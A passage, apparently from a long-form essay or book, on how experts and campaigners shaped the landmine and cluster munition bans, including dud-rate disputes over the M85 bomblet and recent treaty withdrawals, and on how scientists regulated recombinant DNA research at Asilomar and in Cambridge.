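Rutherford, who collected most of these examples, blamed campaigners for spreading inflated figures and journalists for failing to check them. However, some of the largest figures came from governments and experts. Blagden, as a UN official, had suggested that there might be more than 200 million mines worldwide. He also cited the figure of 9 million mines in Kuwait as evidence that an army could easily cross a dense minefield. Kuwait had fewer than a fifth as many, so the quick American breakthrough is weaker evidence for his point.

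Casualty estimates need similar care. Campaigners said that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people each year. Human Rights Watch says the annual toll has fallen from more than 25,000 to about 5,000. But the first figure was a broad estimate and the second counts only recorded casualties, so part of the fall may come from the change in method. In Cambodia, where the early study had found more than 30,000 amputees, a later one counted 24,000 survivors of mine injuries and more than 14,000 deaths.

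These errors did surprisingly little damage. Critics began to question the totals seriously only in the months before the signing, when most governments had already decided. The case for a ban also didn't depend on the totals, since a few mines can close a field. Even Mike Croll, a historian who opposed the ban, accepted that mines caused a humanitarian problem. The totals did mislead people about clearance. In the mid-1990s, the UN projected that clearing the world's mines would take 1,100 years at the pace of the time, even if nobody laid another. By 2026, 32 of the treaty's members had cleared every known minefield on their territory, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on the campaign's annual monitoring report.

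Andy Smith, a mine action specialist, makes a different complaint from within the clearance field. In *Three failings of the campaign to ban landmines (ICBL)* (2019), he argues that campaigners neglected the deminers who put their ideals into practice. He says they did not insist on safe working conditions or campaign for an income for deminers disabled at work. They also accepted the idea that clearance could become faster and cheaper every year, which he thinks endangers deminers and the people who later use the land.

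Campaigners can only partly answer Smith's point about who is harmed by faster clearance. They asked for help for mine victims from the start, and the treaty requires members to provide it. Slow clearance also has victims, because people go on farming land they should avoid. But the danger to deminers was known, since Blagden had estimated one accident for every 1,000 to 2,000 mines destroyed. He thought a fiftyfold increase in manual clearance was necessary to stabilise the situation, and that increase would have killed or injured about 2,000 deminers a year. The campaign's publicity concentrated on injured civilians, who moved audiences most, and deminers with the same injuries got less attention.

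The treaty also leaves out anti-tank mines. The New York Times (1998) published a letter pointing out that these can kill civilians for decades, while the newer American anti-personnel mines deactivate within 15 days. The objection to the treaty's scope is sound, but Blagden's officers had accepted the military value of anti-tank mines, so the campaign would have lost its most useful witnesses by including them.

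### Five withdrawals

No member left the Mine Ban Treaty for a quarter of a century. Liang (2025) reported in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* that the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025, saying that threats to NATO states bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased. Finland joined them. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) called these the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

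| State | Notice to the UN | Withdrawal took effect | Stated reason or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Greater military danger from Russia |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Stronger deterrence and defence; talks on buying or making mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Greater military danger from Russia; conscripts to train with mines from 2026 |
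| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Enemies could exploit its restraint |

Poland's notice, which the United Nations circulated, gives the fullest reasoning. It praises the treaty as a vital instrument and announces the withdrawal "with deep regret". Its military argument is that hostile states could exploit an asymmetry "created by our legal and moral restraint". The notice contains no evidence about how mines perform in battle and doesn't dispute the 1996 findings.

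The campaign opposed the withdrawals with the methods it had used before. In June 2025 Tun Channereth, a Cambodian survivor who had accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf in 1997, delivered an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). None of the five states reversed its decision. The Mines Advisory Group, now MAG, acknowledged the "legitimate fears" of Russia's neighbours and asked them to keep observing the treaty's standards after leaving it.

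Ukraine, a member at war, has instead declared the treaty suspended. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty has no provision for suspension. A member can't withdraw in the middle of a war either, because a withdrawal notice takes effect only when the fighting ends. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of anti-personnel mines has given Russia an asymmetric advantage. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) puts the recorded toll for 2025 at 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide, the highest since 2020. At least 84 percent of them were civilians.

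These events are fair evidence for the rival explanation. The Baltic states joined the Mine Ban Treaty between 2003 and 2005 and Poland ratified it in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote, and all four left when it no longer did. These countries had evidently not reached the last stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's model, in which people stop arguing about a norm.

The withdrawals from the treaty are weaker evidence that the officers of 1996 misjudged the weapon. Their conclusions were about past wars, and some of their premises may no longer hold. Blagden thought that anti-personnel mines were losing their relevance because infantry seldom attacked on foot any more, but soldiers in Ukraine often do. He also stressed how hard it was to keep a long minefield under constant watch, which drones may now make easier. More importantly, the officers had weighed a small military benefit against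 great harm to people. A government that expects an invasion may agree that the benefit is small and still decide that it needs it, though Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. Simpler versions of the argument were easier to refute. In 1999 the American branch of the campaign said that mines had no military value at all, a claim that went further than the campaign's own leaders had gone and that any battlefield where a minefield held would contradict.

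## Cluster munitions and the dispute over failure rates

Experts on landmines argued about whether armies needed the weapon, but the dispute over cluster munitions was mainly about the failure rate, the share of bomblets left unexploded as duds. Manufacturers and several governments said that the best modern bomblets failed less than 1 percent of the time, so a treaty needed to ban only the less reliable ones. Campaigners answered that the figure was wrong, and that even a true rate of 1 percent would leave too many duds.

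### A bomblet with a backup fuze

Cluster munitions had a clear military purpose, which Colin King explained at an expert meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held in Montreux in April 2007. According to the ICRC's *Report of the Expert Meeting* (2007), King said that NATO had expected to face massed Soviet-bloc tanks. A small charge could pierce a tank's thin top armour, so manufacturers packed small bomblets end to end into artillery shells. King thought the 1991 Gulf War was probably the best example of their success, because they demoralised Iraqi units so thoroughly that the ground war lasted only four days. Afterwards, clearance teams recorded more than 95,000 unexploded bomblets in the American sector of Kuwait.

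Israel Military Industries designed the M85 bomblet to fail less often than similar American ones. It weighs 292 grams, and a 155-millimetre shell carries 49 of them. The shell releases the bomblets several hundred metres above the ground. Each one trails a ribbon, whose drag unscrews the firing pin, while the bomblet's spin pushes a slide across until the detonator sits under the pin. This arms the bomblet, which should explode when it lands. If it doesn't, a slow-burning charge should set off the detonator a few seconds later.

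The backup self-destruct mechanism works only if the bomblet has armed, and it uses the same detonator as the main fuze. A bomblet with a jammed slide or a faulty detonator therefore has no working backup.

Supporters of the M85 quoted very low dud rates. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74 percent. The manufacturer claimed 0.06 percent, but that was a "hazardous dud rate", which counts only the duds that have armed. Norwegian People's Aid illustrates the difference with a hypothetical trial of 5,000 bomblets. If 350 fail, the failure rate is 7 percent, but if only 35 of those have armed, the hazardous dud rate is 0.7 percent. This weapon would pass a 1 percent limit on hazardous duds. Germany proposed a limit of this kind in the CCW in 2007.

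Norway's army and its defence scientists also thought that unarmed duds were harmless, and they designed an experiment to prove it. They put 133 unarmed duds into cement mixers, for up to half an hour each, to imitate rough handling and transport. Of these, 32 exploded, including 18 of the 93 M85s. Most people would handle a dud less roughly than a cement mixer does, and when the scientists dropped M85 duds 12 metres onto a steel floor, only 2.4 percent exploded. But the experiment refuted the claim that unarmed duds were safe.

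### Norway's own shells

Norway had 53,000 artillery shells filled with bomblets, about 40 percent of its artillery ammunition. Its military called them "cargo ammunition" and did not count them as cluster munitions. In July 2004 the government told the CCW that it accepted a failure rate of no more than 1 percent, whatever the weather or terrain. In 2006 Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid and Tormod Strand, a journalist at the Norwegian Broadcasting Corporation, established that the shells were cluster munitions, and that one of the two types contained M85 bomblets under a German name.

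By then, trials at the army's test range at Hjerkinn had already produced poor results. In 2005 the M85 had a failure rate of 2.3 percent in a British trial there, and Norway's own stock had a rate of 2.04 percent in a separate trial. The British figure became public after Landmine Action, a London campaign group, requested it under freedom of information law. Norway's defence minister suspended use of the shells and ordered a larger trial.

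In September 2006 the Norwegian army fired 192 shells, containing 9,408 M85 bomblets, at a flat field of sand and gravel where sensors recorded every explosion. The test left 104 bomblets unexploded, a failure rate of 1.11 percent, which slightly exceeded Norway's own limit even though conditions were nearly ideal. The rate was 0.92 percent with the smaller of two propellant charges and 1.47 percent with the larger.

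Richard Moyes of Landmine Action had asked beforehand why the limit was 1 percent and not 2, and what analysis supported it. He suspected that manufacturers and armies had chosen 1 percent because it was about the best they could achieve in trials, without working out how many civilians it would protect.

Ove Dullum of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment still doubted reports of much higher failure rates in Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85s that summer. He accepted an invitation from Norwegian People's Aid to see for himself. According to Borrie, Dullum argued on the first day with Chris Clark, who ran the United Nations clearance centre there, and then visited the strike sites. Dullum later said, "I had to admit that Chris was right."

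Dullum's visit did not cause Norway's change of policy, however. On 24 October 2006 the foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told parliament that Norway would lead work on a ban. Dullum was still in Lebanon ten days later, when the government extended its moratorium until there was a treaty. His findings mattered more abroad, where governments were still defending the M85.

### The strike sites in Lebanon

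Dullum, Østern and King, who by then ran a clearance consultancy, published their study in December 2007, with Moyes as editor. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the research while Norway was leading the talks on a ban, so the government had an interest in the result. The report does set out its evidence site by site, so readers can check the arithmetic.

Israel did not say where it had fired its shells or how many. The researchers worked this out from what the shells had left behind, such as empty casings, base sections and craters, since each shell had carried 49 bomblets. From a list of 107 places where clearance teams had reported the M85 or a similar bomblet without self-destruct, they confirmed 19 as M85 sites and studied six in detail. Three of these had enough remains for a firm count:

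| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Aytarun, 5 km east | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Near Aytarun, 3 km south-east | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In total, 42 of 392 bomblets were duds, or just under 11 percent. The researchers' choices kept this rate down. They assumed four shells at the first site, though they thought three more likely, and they left out shells that had opened too low or not at all. At Bafliyah, three such shells had left another 43 duds, so a farmer there had to avoid 49 in all, a quarter of the bomblets fired at the site.

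The study's main weakness is its choice of sites. Clearance teams reported places where they had found duds, so a strike that left none would have been left out. At another site, the Mines Advisory Group put the failure rate at only 1.5 to 3 percent after a brief visit, though it expected a proper search to find more duds. King and colleagues acknowledged the bias and said they had not set out to calculate an average for all of South Lebanon. Norwegian People's Aid later went further than the study when it wrote that the M85 had failed "at least 10%" of the time in combat.

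But even allowing for this bias, the 1 percent claim is not credible. If each of the 49 bomblets in a shell had a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. The researchers found such a shell among the eight they examined closely.

### Why the trials looked better

Trials avoid much of what goes wrong in war, because gun crews are rested, the ammunition is in good condition and the test range has no vegetation. Impact fuzes work well on hard, bare ground, so the backup self-destruct mechanism is left almost untested. In Norway's 2006 trial, only 35 bomblets armed and then failed to explode on landing. The backup worked in 26 of them and failed in nine. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11. The trial therefore showed little about how well the backup would perform in mud or undergrowth,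 where many more bomblets would depend on it.

The size of the propellant charge also affects the failure rate. A larger charge spins the shell faster, and the extra force can crush or jam a bomblet's fuze as the bomblet leaves the shell. Norwegian guns could not fire the largest charge, but guns with longer barrels, such as those of Britain, Germany, Israel and Switzerland, could.

These explanations do not fully account for a failure rate ten times higher. The ground at the Lebanese sites was mostly hard, the weather was good, and the Israeli gun crews were not under fire. The study could not establish which charges they had used. About half of the duds from shells that opened normally had fully armed, compared with nine of the 104 duds in Norway, which suggests that more of the Israeli explosive parts were faulty. The Israeli bomblets were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones,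 though King and colleagues doubted that this mattered much. A government could reasonably have replied that Israel had fired a bad batch, but it could not have shown before a war that its own batch was better.

More realistic trials would be expensive and dangerous, because someone has to find every dud afterwards. When a participant at Montreux asked Dullum why Norway did not test in such conditions, he replied that doing so regularly would create a big problem with unexploded bombs there.

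### What 1 percent and 10 percent leave behind

The clearance centre in South Lebanon estimated from Israeli press reports that around 4 million bomblets were fired there in 2006. Norwegian People's Aid calculated that a failure rate of 1 percent would have left about 40,000 duds. At the M85's rate of about 10 percent, there would have been 400,000. The actual number was probably higher, perhaps a million, because most of the bomblets were older American types and the centre thought about a quarter had failed.

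| Use | Bomblets | Duds at 1% | Duds at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One M85 shell | 49 | 0 or 1 | About 5 |
| One full load from a rocket launcher | 7,728 | 77 | 773 |
| South Lebanon, 2006 | About 4 million | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 20 million | 200,000 | 2 million |

A rule based on failure rates would also need a way to prove that a weapon complied. If a bomblet's true failure rate is exactly 1 percent, each one has a 99 percent chance of exploding, and the chance that *n* of them all explode is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 bomblets this is about 37 percent, so a test of 100 without a dud is weak evidence of a lower failure rate. For 299 it falls just below 5 percent, and it would be lower still if the failure rate were higher. A tester who finds no duds among 299 bomblets can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is under 1 percent.

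A test that produces one dud must include at least 473 bomblets to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is under 1 percent. A test that produces three duds must include at least 773. Supporting the claimed rate of 0.06 percent would require testing 4,992 bomblets without a single armed dud. In a trial of 10,000 bomblets, no more than 83 could fail if the tester wanted to show a rate under 1 percent. Norway had 104 failures in a slightly smaller trial.

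Seven shells hold enough bomblets for the smallest of these trials, but the result would apply only to the conditions tested. A government would have to repeat the trial for different soils, charges, temperatures and ages of ammunition, and could not cover every combination. Bomblets from the same shell experience the same spin, so they are not fully independent tests. Weapons that meet the limit can also fail small trials. A bomblet with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would produce at least one dud in 299 tests more than three times out of four.

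### From Oslo to Vienna

Norway's officials knew from the landmine talks how to run negotiations outside the CCW. In February 2007 they opened a stand-alone treaty process in Oslo, soon known as the Oslo process. They had hoped for about 30 governments, and 49 came. The United States did not attend, and Norway does not seem to have sent it a formal invitation.

Østern showed the delegates a film that John Rodsted, an Australian photographer, had made while walking through a Lebanese field. It showed seven unexploded bomblets in a line, all M85s with self-destruct mechanisms. Branislav Kapetanović, a former Serbian army deminer who had lost his hands and feet to an American bomblet, had spoken at a campaigners' meeting the day before. Survivors had been almost entirely absent from the CCW talks.

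Støre's opening speech avoided the words "ban" and "prohibition", which opponents might have attacked. The declaration committed governments to conclude a treaty by 2008 that would prohibit "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Governments that wanted to keep their newer bomblets could read this as a ban on only the harmful types, while campaigners could read it as a description of all cluster munitions. Norway's letter of invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, which implied that others did not. The draft declaration left out "those", which worried some European governments, including Britain's. Steffen Kongstad, the diplomat in charge, resisted attempts to settle the definition in Oslo. Forty-six governments joined the declaration, and only Japan, Poland and Romania declined.

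Two months later, at Montreux, the owners of self-destruct bomblets had to answer detailed questions from other experts. Dullum reported that the failure rate in Lebanon was probably more than 5 percent. When asked how Switzerland could trust its own Israeli-made M85s, a Swiss procurement official eventually admitted that it trusted them because they had been assembled in Switzerland. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who would lead the talks on definitions, said afterwards that dealing with cluster munitions had become "a whole lot harder", having seen that no simple technical standard would separate acceptable bomblets from unacceptable ones.

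The burden of proof then shifted over two drafts of the treaty. The first, for a conference in Lima in May 2007, banned any "prohibited cluster munition" and defined the term in its next article. About 15 governments, mostly American allies, took this to mean that the treaty would ban only some cluster munitions. Before the second draft appeared, Moyes and Thomas Nash, the Cluster Munition Coalition's coordinator, feared that the organising states would give in and divide the weapons into good and bad categories. In October, Nash wrote to the organising states to argue for a ban on all cluster munitions, with exceptions only for weapons whose owners could supply strong evidence.

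The draft that Austria circulated three weeks before the Vienna conference in December prohibited all cluster munitions, which it defined as munitions that release explosive bomblets. After the words "It does not mean the following", the draft had three lettered lines containing only dots, and any government that wanted an exception had to fill one in.

France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain argued in Vienna that accuracy and reliability should decide which weapons were acceptable. They pointed out that the ICRC itself had called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. The ICRC's delegates answered that these words described almost all existing cluster munitions and were not a test for making exceptions. The dispute shows that opponents can use an expert body's careful wording against it unless its experts are there to correct them.

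Borrie gives the M85 study much of the credit for what happened next. But the draft with the blank lines had gone out before the study was presented, so the study did not shift the burden of proof, although Dullum's early results may have helped to. The study did make the new position hard to reverse, because the governments asking for an exception had relied on the M85 as their best example. Attendance had also grown, from 68 states in Lima to about twice as many in Vienna, and many of the newcomers owned no cluster munitions and saw no reason to exempt any. Slovakia, Switzerland and Britain still defended self-destruct bomblets at the next conference, in Wellington, which fits Sabatier's expectation that a new finding seldom changes the minds of those whose position it threatens. The study mostly influenced governments that had not yet taken a side.

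### Dublin and the exclusion clause

Governments negotiated the final text in Dublin in the second half of May 2008. They argued about whether members could fight alongside allies that still used cluster munitions, above all the United States, and about whether owners could keep using their stocks for a transition period of some years. The treaty lets members join military operations with states outside it, but it contains no transition period. Britain, which had defended the M85 for more than a year, announced during the talks that it would give up all its cluster munitions. On 30 May the conference adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

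Article 2 fills in the blank lines from Vienna. It leaves out munitions that release smoke, flares or chaff, those designed only for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. It also leaves out a munition with explosive bomblets, but only if the munition has all five of these characteristics:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive bomblets.
- Each bomblet weighs more than 4 kilograms.
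- Each is designed to detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that makes it deactivate itself.

The list does not include a failure rate. The M85 falls far short of qualifying, since a shell holds 49 of them and each weighs less than a thirteenth of the minimum. An inspector could confirm this by opening one shell, whereas checking a 1 percent failure limit would have required thousands of test firings and a debate about how the soil affected the results. Dullum had come up with the idea of a minimum weight almost a year earlier, in long discussions with Østern. Experts thus helped to discredit the failure rate as a standard and then supplied another that negotiators could use.

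The clause exempts expensive munitions that search for individual tanks, which Germany already planned to buy in place of its older bomblets and which poorer countries could not easily afford. Their lower risk to civilians is a reasonable justification, because they do not saturate an area and their batteries soon run out. But states without access to them had reason to see the distinction as convenient for rich armies.

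France withdrew its Ogre bomblet, which also had a self-destruct mechanism, when it signed the treaty. By the time of the American transfers to Ukraine discussed below, members had destroyed 1.47 million cluster munitions containing 178 million bomblets. Ninety-four states, some of which owned the weapon, had signed on the first day, far more than the third of all states that Finnemore and Sikkink thought might start a rush to join. But only 111 had fully joined when the transfers began. Without the largest producers and users, reaching the threshold did not bring the rapid spread their theory predicted.

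### Ukraine and Lithuania

The strongest argument against the ban comes from armies that expect to face a larger enemy. A few cluster shells can hit troops and vehicles spread over a wide area, which matters most when ammunition is short. In July 2023 the United States began to send cluster shells to Ukraine. Neither country belonged to the convention. American officials said that Ukraine was running out of ordinary ammunition and had strong reason to use the shells carefully because it would be defending its own land.

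The US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine revived the dispute over failure rates. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* rejects the American claim that no more than 2.35 percent of the bomblets would fail. Press reports identified them as the M42 and M46, old types with no self-destruct mechanism, and the organisation expected at least 20 percent to fail. That would leave at least 20,000 duds for every 100,000 bomblets, compared with at most 2,350 under the American figure.

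The American figure is hard to accept as a forecast for combat. It is almost the same as the 2.3 percent that British testers found for the M85, a more advanced bomblet, which then failed about four times as often in Lebanon. The Norwegian figure is less solid than the M85 study because it is an estimate from clearance experience, not a count of shells and duds at particular sites. Neither figure is enough to decide whether Ukraine was right to use the shells. A government can accept that many will fail and still judge that losing ground to an invader would harm its people more.

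Lithuania, by contrast, cited security concerns but also argued that the technology had improved since 2008. It notified the United Nations on 6 September 2024 that it was withdrawing from the convention, and in March 2025 it became the first state to leave. Its notice referred to "significant advancements" and to safety features that it said now reduced the humanitarian problem. The owners of the M85 had made a similar claim in 2007.

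Norwegian People's Aid replied by re-releasing the study by King and colleagues in September 2025. In its notice, the organization acknowledged that manufacturers, notably in Russia, have developed new self-destruct mechanisms since 2008, but maintained that the study's main conclusions stand. It argued that small bomblets force designers to trade reliability against effect, and that a complicated backup fuze can make duds harder to clear. It also calculated that 500 large missiles with single warheads would leave 50 duds at a 10 percent failure rate, while the same missiles carrying 950 bomblets each would leave 47,500 at the same rate.

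The notice recommends guided missiles, modern high-explosive shells and munitions that find their own targets instead. It does not discuss what these cost or how quickly a small country could buy them, which are serious questions for a state that borders Russia. It also has no field measurements of the newer bomblets, so its technical case still rests on evidence from Lebanon in 2006 and on general reasoning about small fuzes. That is a fair answer to an untested claim that bomblets have improved, but the notice could not oblige Lithuania to supply evidence. Governments that wanted to keep a bomblet during the negotiations had to convince the others that it was safe, whereas a member that wants to leave the convention only has to give its reasons and, if it is not at war, wait six months.

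## Recombinant DNA and the limits of scientists' self-regulation

In the 1970s a group of molecular biologists warned about their own experiments, unlike the deminers and bomb disposal officers, who had warned about weapons that other people made. The biologists then wrote most of the rules for those experiments. Their warning became government guidelines in three years, mostly through committees of scientists. Dissenting scientists, environmental groups and local residents asked why the people who wanted to do the experiments should decide how safe they were.

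### What the biologists feared

DNA carries an organism's genes. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often species that do not normally exchange genes. By the early 1970s, scientists could cut DNA at particular points with restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to defend themselves against foreign DNA. One of these enzymes, EcoRI, left "sticky ends", so any two pieces it cut would fit together. A scientist could then attach a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). The bacteria copied the gene as they multiplied.

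*E. coli* was the standard laboratory bacterium, but other strains live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists feared that an engineered strain carrying antibiotic resistance, a toxin gene, or genes from a tumour-causing virus might infect a laboratory worker and spread. Nobody had seen this happen or knew how likely it was.

The first dispute concerned an experiment planned in 1971 by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. His group wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan on a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. In the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Mertz recalls Berg asking "who is this kook?" But after consulting colleagues, Berg could not convince himself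 that the experiment posed no risk to other people, so he halted the work.

Part of the problem was that many newcomers to the field were biochemists who had little experience with germs and treated viruses much like chemicals. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), laboratories handled viruses on open benches, and workers transferred cultures by sucking them into a pipette with only a cotton plug for protection. Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 1975 and helped shape much of the history he describes.

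### A letter and a voluntary pause

In June 1973, at a small research meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described using EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Someone remarked that they could now combine any DNA. Two younger researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, gave it half an hour the next morning. The participants agreed to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a study. A slim majority wanted to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* that September.

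The Academy turned to Berg. He and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Some of them worried that a moratorium would infringe on scientists' right to choose their own research, but they decided to call for one. In July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other viruses. The letter's eleven signatories also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

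The signers admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". People still took them seriously, partly because they were asking for limits on their own work. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose technique had caused the alarm, both signed. The retired generals who called landmines dispensable were credible for a similar reason.

The pause seems to have held. One company that sold restriction enzymes told buyers in an enclosed notice not to use them for the deferred experiments. The Medical Research Council effectively banned the same work in Britain, where a technician had caught smallpox in a London laboratory the year before and two people had died in the outbreak.

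### Asilomar in February 1975

The international meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg drew up the list from his colleagues' recommendations. The journalists had to promise not to publish anything until the meeting ended.

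Some of the field's sharpest critics did not attend. Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists, wanted the public to decide whether the research should go ahead. The organisers invited one of its members, Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, whose team had isolated a single gene in 1969 and then warned the press that the work could be misused. He could not come, and they turned down the junior colleague he suggested because they wanted senior scientists. Berg thought he had invited another critic, Jonathan King of MIT, but King said he had not been invited. Peterson takes these details from Sheldon Krimsky's history, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin 1978) says instead that the critics boycotted the meeting. Roger Dworkin attended as one of the four lawyers, but he did not handle the invitations, so Krimsky's version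 is probably more accurate.

Science for the People sent an open letter to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. The group did not believe that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and it wanted the pause on certain experiments to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies on the third morning but never formally discussed the letter.

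The organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, reminded participants that they were not there to decide whether the research should be done, or how to prevent its use in biological weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons and could have explained the threat. Dworkin recalled that the chairs ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order until the third evening. The one exception was speakers' repeated argument that scientists must avoid outside control.

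Even on safety, the participants were far apart at first. Berg later said that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and applying stricter precautions to riskier ones. Scientists no longer had to choose between a ban and complete freedom. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the resulting scale:

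| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
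| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, bacteria tested to confirm that they cannot spread |
| Too high for now | Using DNA from the most dangerous germs or genes for toxins; growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that make a harmful product | None sufficient, so scientists should wait |

The weakened bacteria were largely the idea of Sydney Brenner, a British biologist. He proposed breeding strains that would die outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend only on physical barriers and careful workers.

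On the third evening Dworkin told the scientists that they could be liable if their work injured anyone, and that the Department of Labor might have authority over their laboratories. Lawyers would have found this obvious, he wrote, but it shocked the audience. Several organisers sat up that night to draft the final statement, and they told him that the legal session had strongly influenced it. Participants received the draft at half past eight the next morning and had to finish by noon. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the meeting, but only four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

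The next day, an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for NIH-funded research. Few cases better fit the theory that when experts agree, they guide officials who are unsure what to do.

### Turning the statement into guidelines

NIH took another sixteen months to write its permanent guidelines. Many biologists thought the committee's first full draft, in the summer of 1975, was weaker than the Asilomar statement. Berg objected, as did 48 scientists in a joint letter, and the committee tightened the draft in December.

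Fredrickson thought NIH also had to consult the public. In February 1976 he presented the draft to a second panel, which included two students, two ethicists, a judge and a former presidential adviser on consumer affairs, and he invited groups such as Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club to comment. Some scientists disliked this, and one official warned that others were "close to mutiny" over the delay.

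NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and protective clothing. They also graded bacteria from EK1 to EK3. In an EK2 strain, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. NIH had no legal power to regulate, so it could only withhold grants, which meant little to a private company. It also had an interest in the success of the research it was supposed to restrain.

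### The hearings in Cambridge

On the day NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held an evening meeting to question Harvard's scientists. The university wanted to convert a laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and some of its biologists had objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long feuded with Harvard, warned of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein" (Cambridge Day, 2026). Protesters outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation".

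According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci asked the scientists to stop using abbreviations because most people in the room were not experts. When councillors asked whether the risk was zero, the scientists replied with probabilities, which did little to reassure them. Councillor Saundra Graham reasoned that scientists must be deeply divided if politicians had to settle the question for them.

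The scientists were divided, with Nobel laureates on both sides. George Wald of Harvard argued against the research, while Lederberg wrote to Vellucci to defend it. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped the city regulate private laboratories, recalls that many people took the scientists' earlier voluntary pause as an admission that the work was dangerous.

Science for the People had by now taken the warning to the public. Its Boston members wrote about the threat to local people's health in the group's *Current Opinion* (1976), but in *Dealing With Experts* they changed the question to who would benefit if the research succeeded. Supporters promised better crops and new drugs. The group replied that hunger and much illness had social causes that genetic engineering would not remove, however safe the laboratories were.

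The council held a second hearing on 7 July, paused the disputed research for about six months and appointed a review board of residents. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk from a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards.

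The council, including Vellucci, voted unanimously for an ordinance in February 1977. The ordinance prohibited experiments that needed more than a P3 laboratory and EK2 bacteria, and created a city committee to oversee the rest. According to the National Library of Medicine, universities also had to put laboratory technicians on their safety committees and train staff who did the work. The technicians would have been among the first to fall ill, but none had been at Asilomar.

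The Cambridge board, which had no molecular biologists, agreed with the scientists on the main point and noticed some things they had missed. This is good evidence against the fear that ordinary people would simply have banned the research, though it comes from only one city. The board also had four months, much longer than most public hearings allow. *A Controversy On Tape*, a study of the oral histories that the historian Charles Weiner collected at the time, describes how Asilomar came to stand for secrecy and Cambridge for public participation, and warns that Weiner's interviews helped create a myth about the city.

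### The bills that scientists opposed

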